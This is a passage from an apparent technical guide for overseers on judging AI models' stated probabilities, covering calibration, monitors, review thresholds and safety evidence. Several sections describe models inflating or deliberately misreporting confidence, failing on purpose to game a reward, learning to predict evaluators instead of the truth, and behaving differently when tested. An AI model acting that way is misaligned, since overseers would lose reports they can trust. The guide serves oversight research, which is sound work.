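The models also tended to make decisions even when they lacked the information they needed. When the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, the untrained models, answering directly, correctly identified what information they had in only 11 to 43% of cases. An overseer using a small model should therefore ask for the probability before mentioning any costs, and check that both costs are present before asking for a decision.

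### Testing a belief without knowing the costs

Often nobody has told the model how bad each kind of error is, and its choices may reflect preferences that the overseer can't see. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two tests that still work in these cases.

One test checks whether the stated probability includes all the information about the outcome that the model's action reveals. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, and 45% of those patients have it. It clears the other 60, and 20% of those have it. Overall, 30% of the patients have the disease, so the stated probability is calibrated, but the diagnoses reflect information that is missing from it. Splitting the group by diagnosis would add 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015 to what Murphy calls resolution.

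The other test checks whether, as the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are better if the patient has the disease. With several possible actions, it checks whether this holds under at least one set of preferences.

The researchers ran both tests on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of task and model, the action carried information beyond the stated probability. Adding the action to a statistical predictor cut its squared error by about 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. As expected, recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the extra information. The models did better on the direction test. Their choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations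 and clearly violated the test's requirement in only one.

These tests can show that a stated probability fails to explain a model's choices, but passing them is weaker evidence that the model believes the number. Yamin, Tang and colleagues proved that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some nearly rational agent who believes the stated number. A sufficiently capable model could also behave that way while deliberately misreporting its probability.

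### Why agreement with action isn't accuracy

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one hidden number per case could explain everything a model said and did about it. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave the model 16 prompts per case, asking for a numerical probability in one, a choice among five levels of likelihood in two, and a decision in the other 13.

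Their statistical model gives each case a belief z between 0 and 1, and assumes for each decision that

ln(P(act)/(1 − P(act))) = a + b × ln(z/(1 − z)).

The numbers a and b describe how the language model responds to that prompt. For instance, if a = −2.2 and b = 2, the model acts half the time when z = 0.75, so 0.75 is its effective threshold. The researchers inferred z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

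For the most capable models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other responses. Performance here means how much better than chance each one ranks cases. For example, if chance is 0.50, the inferred belief scores 0.90 and the stated probability scores 0.87, the stated probability recovers 0.37/0.40, or about 92%. Weaker models did worse, and the wording of the decision affected them more. They often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the action as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent.

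Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, seems to point the other way. Models first answered a question and rated their confidence. In a later prompt they saw their answer again and either committed to it, which would show it to a user, or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the earlier confidence predicted each outcome:

gap = AUROC for committing − AUROC for being correct.

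For four models without reasoning, on two tests each, the median gap was 0.13 when the models chose among ten worded levels of confidence and 0.018 for calibrated token probabilities. For four reasoning models, the median gap for stated confidence was 0.16.

The two findings are compatible because Smolin and Wilder's 90% measures whether a model's responses are consistent with one another, not whether they are true. Suppose a model believes a common misconception, gives it a probability of 95% and acts on it every time. The stated probability predicts the model's actions well even though the belief is false. Both studies found that stated confidence is a good guide to what a model will do, and Kumaran also found that it is a poorer guide to whether the model is right.

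A positive gap alone doesn't mean that something is wrong with the confidence, because a perfectly calibrated model that acts on its probabilities can have one. For example, such a model might give 90% to half its answers and 60% to the rest, and commit whenever its confidence is above 75%. Its confidence would predict commitment with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some answers at 90% are wrong and many at 60% are right. The gap would be 0.30.

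To address this problem, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision to commit (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither, so this is good evidence that stated confidence contains something besides an estimate of being right, at least in the models without reasoning. The argument requires token probabilities to capture most of the information the model has about its answer, which they don't do after a chain of thought. Among the reasoning models, stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

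The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B are consistent with this account. A probe that read them just after the answer, before the model had seen the choice to commit or abstain, predicted what the model would choose with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached about 0.66. An overseer who trains a probe should therefore use answers graded for correctness as labels, because a probe trained on the model's own decisions may predict those decisions very well and still miss most of the model's confident errors.

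A model that acts on its beliefs may still have different beliefs in different runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each chain of thought. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the chains of thought. To predict what an agent is about to do, an overseer should therefore ask for the probability in the same run in which the agent will act.

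### Coherence checks

A model's probabilities can also contradict one another. Suppose a model gives 60% to a bill passing and 50% to it not passing. If it bets on those probabilities, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It would spend $1.10 and collect $1, losing 10 cents whether or not the bill passes. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be vulnerable to Dutch books, because the probabilities they assign to a statement and its negation need not add up to 1.

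*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns this into a measure of how serious a contradiction is. It treats the stated probabilities as prices from a market maker that pays according to the logarithmic score, and computes the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. For probabilities a for an event and b for its opposite, this works out as

profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a))).

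The profit is zero when a + b = 1. Probabilities of 60% and 50% give a profit of 0.010, which is about the threshold for failing the check. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 55% and 50% give a profit of 0.0025, while 6% and 99%, which also add up to 105%, give 0.022. This suits an overseer with a strict threshold, because a five-point error matters far more at 99% than at 50%.

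Another check is whether a model's probability for an event matches the one implied by its other probabilities. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease. It also gives the patient a 50% chance of being a smoker, and puts the risk of disease at 50% for a smoker and 20% for a non-smoker. Together these imply a risk of 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%, five points more than the model stated. Yamin, Tang and colleagues ran this check on their medical tasks and found that the models' probabilities were typically much less consistent than those of a statistical model fitted to the data. Models that did well on tests of whether they act on their stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well on this one, so an overseer needs both kinds of check.

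### Betting prompts

Asking a model directly for betting odds works badly, at least in older models. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair odds on their answers to questions about cause and effect. GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers, and for 81% when the question was shorter. Odds of 1:1 mean a probability of 50%, yet the model got 67% of the questions right. Offering a specific bet that the model can accept or decline is safer. A bet that wins $2 if the event happens and loses $1 if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/3. For a bet that wins $1 or loses $4, the threshold is 4/5.

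Some prompts let the model choose its stake. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency at even odds, starting with 1,000,000. Betting didn't make the predictions significantly more accurate (81.5% against 79.1%, p = 0.089), but larger stakes went with better predictions:

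| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The largest bets were very accurate, but they made up only 3% of the total. Treated as a forecast, the four stake groups have a resolution of 0.005, compared with a variance in outcomes (UNC) of 0.151, so they explain about 3.5% of that variance. Some of this may come from the design of the experiment. The models learned the results after each round, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the fourth. Their winnings also raised the average balance to 4.3 million before the last round. Since stakes couldn't exceed the balance, large bets were much easier to make late in the game, when predictions were already better.

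The size of a model's stake can depend on its betting rule as well as its probability of winning, p. At even odds, a bettor who cares only about the average payoff should stake the maximum whenever p is above 50%. A bettor who wants the balance to grow steadily might stake a fraction 2p − 1 of it, which is 20% at p = 0.6 and 80% at p = 0.9. The overseer doesn't know which rule the model follows, if any, so stakes, like any other raw score, need recalibration before they can be read as probabilities.

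### Incentives to misreport

A proper score encourages honest reports only if the model acts to improve its score. Sun and colleagues told the models that their probabilities would be scored with a quadratic rule, but a sentence in a prompt doesn't itself reward or penalize a model. It may still change the reply. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that mentioning such a score changed the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking again did, and changed Llama's considerably more.

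Training attaches real rewards to the probabilities a model states, but other rewards can outweigh the score. Suppose an agent believes its work has an 80% chance of being right, and the overseer releases anything rated 95% or more. Reporting 95% worsens the agent's expected Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225. If training also rewards finished tasks, and release is worth more than 0.0225 to the agent, it gains by exaggerating. If release is worth exactly 0.0225, the agent gains by reporting 95% whenever its actual belief is between 80% and 95%. Those answers would all have the same stated probability, so recalibration could not separate them.

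*The Confidence Game* (2026) studies this conflict as a repeated game in which a user decides whether to delegate to an agent that reports its own confidence. In nearly every state of the game, the language model playing the agent severely inflated its confidence. On real tasks, strategic incentives made its confidence less calibrated and less informative. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that benchmarks rewarding guesses can also encourage inflated confidence.

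Rewarding the report can also distort the answer. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) shows when a researcher can pay people for an honest belief about their own choice without changing that choice. In a multiple-choice test that pays for each right answer, the researcher can also pay for the probability that a given answer is right without changing the answers people give. This fits the RLCR reward, under which a model does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating its true confidence. But any payment for the probability that the total score exceeds some cutoff can change people's answers. Someone who expects to land near the cutoff could fail on purpose and confidently predict failure. An overseer who trains an agent on a batch of tasks should therefore reward it for reporting honest confidence in each task, not in whether the batch will pass.

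### When nobody can observe the outcome

Scoring a probability also requires knowing the outcome. If nobody can tell whether a piece of code contains a subtle fault, the reward has to come from an evaluator's judgment, and a model may learn to predict that judgment instead of whether the fault exists. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a system to report what it believes, even about facts its developers can't observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training method of a certain kind can guarantee that a system will do this.

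The proof compares two agents. One gives the answer it considers most probable, which is how the paper defines honesty. The other gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable. If the evaluator is right on every training case, both agents get the maximum reward throughout training. They differ only on cases that fool the evaluator, and training contains none. A method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may therefore produce either one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, the agent that imitates the evaluator gets more reward than the honest one.

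The proof covers single best answers, but the same ambiguity arises for probabilities. A model might assign a program a 60% chance of being safe and a 95% chance of passing review. If every verdict in training was correct, a Brier score based on those verdicts would reward reporting the chance of safety and reporting the chance of passing review equally.

How much this matters in practice depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Real training may favour the agent that reports its own belief, for example because that is simpler than simulating a reviewer, or it may favour the simulator. The theorem gives no probability for either. The result rules out a guarantee from rewards for behaviour alone, but it doesn't cover methods that use a model's internal states, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as one source of better feedback. The proof also assumes that agents act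 optimally under every change in their environment, which no current model does, and that the model shares its developers' concepts. Without shared concepts the problem would probably be harder, since an honest answer has no clear meaning if the model lacks the concept in the question.

The tests of action in this section wouldn't expose a model that consistently reported and acted on the evaluator's view. An overseer can look for such a model with cases where the truth is known but the usual evaluator gets it wrong. For example, engineers could plant faults in 200 programs, keep the ones that reviewers pass, and ask the model for the probability that each is safe. If it gives these programs the same high probabilities as sound ones, it has either missed the faults or learned to predict the reviewers. If it can also point out the faults when asked to look for them, it is much less likely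 to have missed them.

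## Deciding when oversight may act on the probability

An overseer can judge a probability by the losses that decisions based on it would have caused. The overseer can calculate these losses from the invented record of 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong. Suppose each review adds a loss of 1, each released error adds a loss of 6, and reviewers catch every error. The threshold rule is then to review an answer when its probability of being wrong is above 1/6, or equivalently when its confidence is below 0.833.

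| Policy | Reviews | Errors released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Act on method A's original values | 200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Act on A's recalibrated values | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Act on method B's values | 500 | 50 | 800 |
| Know exactly which answers are wrong | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Calibration keeps a signal from doing harm, but the savings come from resolution. Acting on A's original values costs 400 more than reviewing everything, because A gives 0.95 to 800 answers of which only 75% are correct. Recalibration lowers A's two values to 0.75 and 0.50, both below the threshold, so the overseer reviews everything. This removes the extra cost but saves nothing. B saves 200 because it picks out 500 answers that are right 90% of the time. Recalibrating B changes no decisions here, since its top value only moves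 from 1.00 to 0.90.

Resolution saves money only if it puts answers on different sides of the threshold, and the threshold moves with the cost of an error:

| Cost of a released error | Cheapest policy without a method | A, original | A, recalibrated | B, original | B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 900 | 800 | 650 | 650 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 |

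When the penalty for an error is 3, even A's small resolution has some value after recalibration. B's original probabilities also become harmful once the penalty exceeds 10, because 10% of the answers it rates as certain are wrong.

### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have used this kind of calculation since the early twentieth century. Their cost-loss model applies the same rule, with a threshold of C/L, to someone who can pay C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss of L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, measures a forecast by the share of the possible saving that it delivers:

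value = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E*),

where E is the expense when acting on the forecast, E* is the expense with perfect knowledge, and E₀ is the expense of the cheaper fixed policy, always protecting or never protecting. In the example with errors costing 6, E₀ is 1,000 and E* is 300. The value is −0.57 for A's original values, 0 for its recalibrated values and 0.29 for B.

A forecast that helps one user can be useless to another. Richardson evaluated a single yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a C/L of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probabilities from an ensemble of forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each user could apply a different threshold. An AI monitor that serves several teams should therefore output a probability instead of a fixed alarm.

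The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the skill score equals the overall value only if users' C/L ratios are spread evenly. Real ratios seem to be mostly low. Richardson cites studies that put them at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. An overseer who knows the costs should compute the value at those costs instead of relying on the skill score.

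### Rare failures

If one case in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that always gives a probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.001. That looks excellent, but the monitor never finds a bad case.

By comparison, suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 cases and catches 80 of the 100 bad ones. If it assigns each group its true frequency of bad cases, 8% for the flagged cases and 0.02% for the rest, its Brier score is 0.00094, which also rounds to 0.001. Its skill score is only 0.06, but its value is 0.78 if a review costs 1 and a missed failure costs 500. Reviewing nothing would then cost 50,000, while reviewing the flagged cases would cost 1,000 + 20 × 500 = 11,000. Richardson found a similar gap in forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions. The forecasts had a Brier skill score of 0.06 but a value of about 0.6 for the users who benefited most.

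For rare failures, the overseer should therefore check resolution as a share of UNC, how many failures a given number of reviews would catch, and calibration near the threshold. The threshold in this example is 1/500, or 0.2%. Stating 0.1% for cases with a true rate of 0.4% does harm because it puts them on the wrong side of the threshold, while stating 8% for cases with a true rate of 4% is harmless because both figures are above it. Random sampling finds few cases near the threshold, so the overseer should grade extra cases from that range and give them less weight when computing overall scores.

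A monitor lowers the average loss only if it needs fewer than L/C reviews per failure caught. Here it needs 12.5, far below the L/C of 500. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that warnings for increasingly rare weather events eventually fail this test unless the warnings become rarer than the events, because forecasts typically catch a smaller share of the most extreme events.

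Minimizing the average loss may also be the wrong goal. Stephenson simulates months of daily warnings for a hazard that occurs on one day in 30. The average loss is lowest when 8% of the days without the hazard get a false alarm, but the loss in a very bad month is lowest when 23% do. An organization that couldn't survive one very bad month should therefore review more cases than it would under the threshold rule.

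### What a test without failures can support

If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number of cases as 299, because a system that fails 1% of the time passes 299 independent tests with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. In general, n cases without an error support an error rate below about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs.

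The bound applies only to the kind of case the testers counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. For one result, OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task. For another, Anthropic counted different tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a Gemini report, a challenge counts as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. Three hundred runs of one task without a failure give no bound for other tasks. A bound also cannot be calculated from a reported 0% if the number of trials is missing.

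Graders can also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evaluating medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly events were looked for before interpreting a count of zero. If graders notice only half of all errors, 300 cases with no detected errors support an error rate below 2%, not 1%.

More informative tests need fewer cases to provide the same evidence. Kaur considers an attack that would succeed 90% of the time if a model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. One failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If an unsafe model gives harmful replies to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and a safe one to 0.05%, it takes about 4,400 prompts without a harmful reply to get the same evidence. An attack that would succeed 90% of the time in both cases provides no evidence when it fails, just as a method with no resolution can't rank answers.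 These success rates are hypothetical, and measuring them requires models already known to be safe or unsafe.

Extrapolation can extend a test further. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each query produces a harmful behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines model steering with rare-event statistics to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a given prompt from fewer samples. Both methods are better than assuming an unseen failure can't happen, but the forecasts hold only if new queries resemble the tested ones.

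### Agents that take many steps

Small errors in confidence compound over a long task. If an agent states 99% confidence in each of 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed, the implied chance that the task succeeds is 82%. If the true success rate per step is 97%, the actual chance is only 54%.

Steps are rarely independent, so multiplying their probabilities of success, even perfectly calibrated ones, can give the wrong probability for the whole task. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, and never if one succeeds only when the other fails.

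Overconfidence at each step can matter more than dependence between steps. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four quiz questions and multiplied its stated probabilities. ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. Errors were correlated in only one of the four conditions. That correlation was small and barely distinguishable from zero, and overconfidence had about ten times as large an effect. Dependence was stronger in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. If steps were independent, Qwen3.5-9B's true step success rates would give it a 49% chance of taking 20 steps without a setback, but the actual share was 62%.

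An overseer can avoid multiplying by asking the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues did this in ALFWorld and on HotpotQA questions, which the agent answered by searching in up to six steps. The gaps are the stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Gap early in the task | Gap late in the task |
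|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four were badly overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure comes from just 13 forecasts. One reason is that tasks going badly tend to run longer, and the forecasts didn't fall enough to reflect this. Averaging over all steps can hide the problem, since early underconfidence partly cancels late overconfidence. An overseer should therefore check calibration separately at each stage, and report whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

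Each method should also have to beat a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, the step count had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the stated forecasts. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance. Recalibration cut their calibration error to less than 0.001, but only by making them nearly constant, with the same Brier score as a constant forecast. On HotpotQA, however, Gemini's forecasts ranked successes above failures more often than the step count did.

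Coding agents also combine high confidence with low resolution. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 software tasks and then judged whether the finished code was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its solutions an average 73% probability of being correct, but 35% worked, and its AUROC was 0.58. Platt scaling reduced its ECE to 0.01 but did not change how it ranked the solutions, so an overseer would still have little idea which ones to check. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but did not raise it for GPT. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is certain.

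Falling confidence during a task wasn't a useful warning either. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of tasks and GPT's in 71%, and it fell about as much when they succeeded as when they failed. Newer models may do better, but overestimation also occurs outside coding. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested as embodied agents generally overestimated how much of a task they had completed, even after finishing.

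Evidence from an agent's whole run can predict its success better than its stated confidence does. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed 48 features of the token probabilities across all of an agent's steps, such as how confidence changed between steps. They then fitted a simple formula to runs with known outcomes. On GPQA's science questions, the formula had an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.593 for stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the gain was small (0.644 against 0.614). The method needs token probabilities for every step.

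When oversight acts on a probability matters as much as how accurate the probability is, because a check at the end of a task can come too late. In ALFWorld, the first wrong step came on average 35% of the way through the task for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama, and both models were about 85% confident in that step. The agents undid the damage in roughly six out of ten of these tasks but completed at most one in ten, because they had used up too many steps.

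The threshold should also depend on how much damage the next step could do and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose two actions each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and asking a person costs $10. Opening the wrong file would cost $5 to fix, so the expected loss is $0.50 and asking isn't worthwhile. Sending a confidential document to the wrong person might cost $1,000, so the expected loss is $100 and the agent should ask. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how much an intervention would improve the outcome, not only the risk of failure.

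When an agent can retry a dangerous task, its chance of completing it depends on how much progress it keeps after a failure. Testers often split such a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. If an agent has a 5% chance of passing each of four milestones and gets 20 attempts in total, it completes the task with a probability of about 0.01% if every failure sends it back to the start, but 1.6% if it keeps its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a test in which the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Testers can then be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only for up to 10 if they erase none. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than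 in the test, which the test can't confirm.

### When a calibration expires

A calibration applies only to one model version, prompt, mix of topics and group of settings. Switching to a stronger model can make calibration worse. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error was about twice as high (0.248 against 0.125). Early in a task, Qwen's forecasts were too low and Gemini's were too high, so a correction fitted to Qwen would have made Gemini's early forecasts worse.

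After any such change, the overseer should stop releasing answers without review until the method passes a new test. Providers can also change a model without notice, and users can start asking about new topics, so the overseer should also test the method routinely on seed questions. These should include recent questions on the topics users now ask about and a fixed set for detecting changes in the model.

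Suppose the overseer releases the answers to which B gives 1.00, and the loss from an error is again 6. Release is worthwhile as long as fewer than 16.7% of these answers are wrong. To check this, the overseer can grade 100 seed answers with a confidence of 1.00 and suspend release if 17 or more are wrong. If the error rate is still 10%, this test raises a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 25%, the test misses the change about 2% of the time. In a year of weekly tests, though, the chance of at least one false alarm is about two thirds. After a failed test, the overseer should therefore run a larger one and send every answer to review in the meantime.

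Live data can mislead because the overseer normally learns whether an answer was right only if someone reviewed it. Under method B, half of the reviewed answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the released ones. If the released answers got worse, the review records wouldn't show it. Reviewing a random tenth of the answers that would otherwise go out unchecked would reveal the change. For every 1,000 answers, this adds 50 reviews and catches about five errors. Counting each caught error as worth six reviews, the net burden is 50 − 5 × 6 = 20 reviews.

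### An acceptance procedure

The procedure has three levels, and a probability should pass each one before the overseer relies on it for the next. It may rank cases for review once the overseer has done the following:

1. Define the target event, the grading rule and the costs of both errors, and fix the model version, prompt and settings.
2. Grade a few hundred random cases from real use, and count how many errors a fixed number of reviews would find. The score must find more than a simple alternative, such as ranking by topic, answer length or the number of steps taken, by a margin too large to be chance. In the invented record, 500 reviews would find about 150 errors if chosen at random, 175 if chosen by method A and 250 if chosen by B. Calibration isn't needed at this level.

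It may release cases without review if it also passes these checks:

3. Recalibrate the score on some graded cases and test it on others, including whole topics left out of the fitting. The threshold rule must cost less on the test cases than both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.
4. Put an upper 95% limit on the error rate among the cases that the rule would release, and require it to be below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If 50 of 500 such cases are wrong, the limit is below 13%, which passes when the threshold is 16.7%. If 5 of 50 are wrong, the limit is about 20%, which fails. Repeat this for each important topic and, for agents, at each stage where the rule will apply.
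5. Look for incentives to misreport, and include planted errors that the usual reviewers miss.
6. Set up the random reviews and seed tests before the first release, and decide in advance which result will return every case to review.

A claim of safety needs further evidence:

7. State the claim as a rate for a defined kind of case, such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations next month will contain dangerous medical advice".
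8. Support it with observed outcomes, since a low probability from the model is not itself evidence that failures are rare. This claim needs about 3,000 independent, representative conversations without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure, and more if graders miss some. Test separately whether the system behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested.
9. If the required rate is too low to test directly, restrict what the system can do. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proves most of a program's behaviour correct and samples only the remainder. An agent's permissions can play a similar role. If a certain failure requires write access, and only one task in 1,000 grants it, then 3,000 clean runs of those tasks support an overall rate below about one in a million. This works only if the restriction really prevents the failure everywhere else. If the overseer can't show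 that, people should keep reviewing the cases in which the failure could occur.
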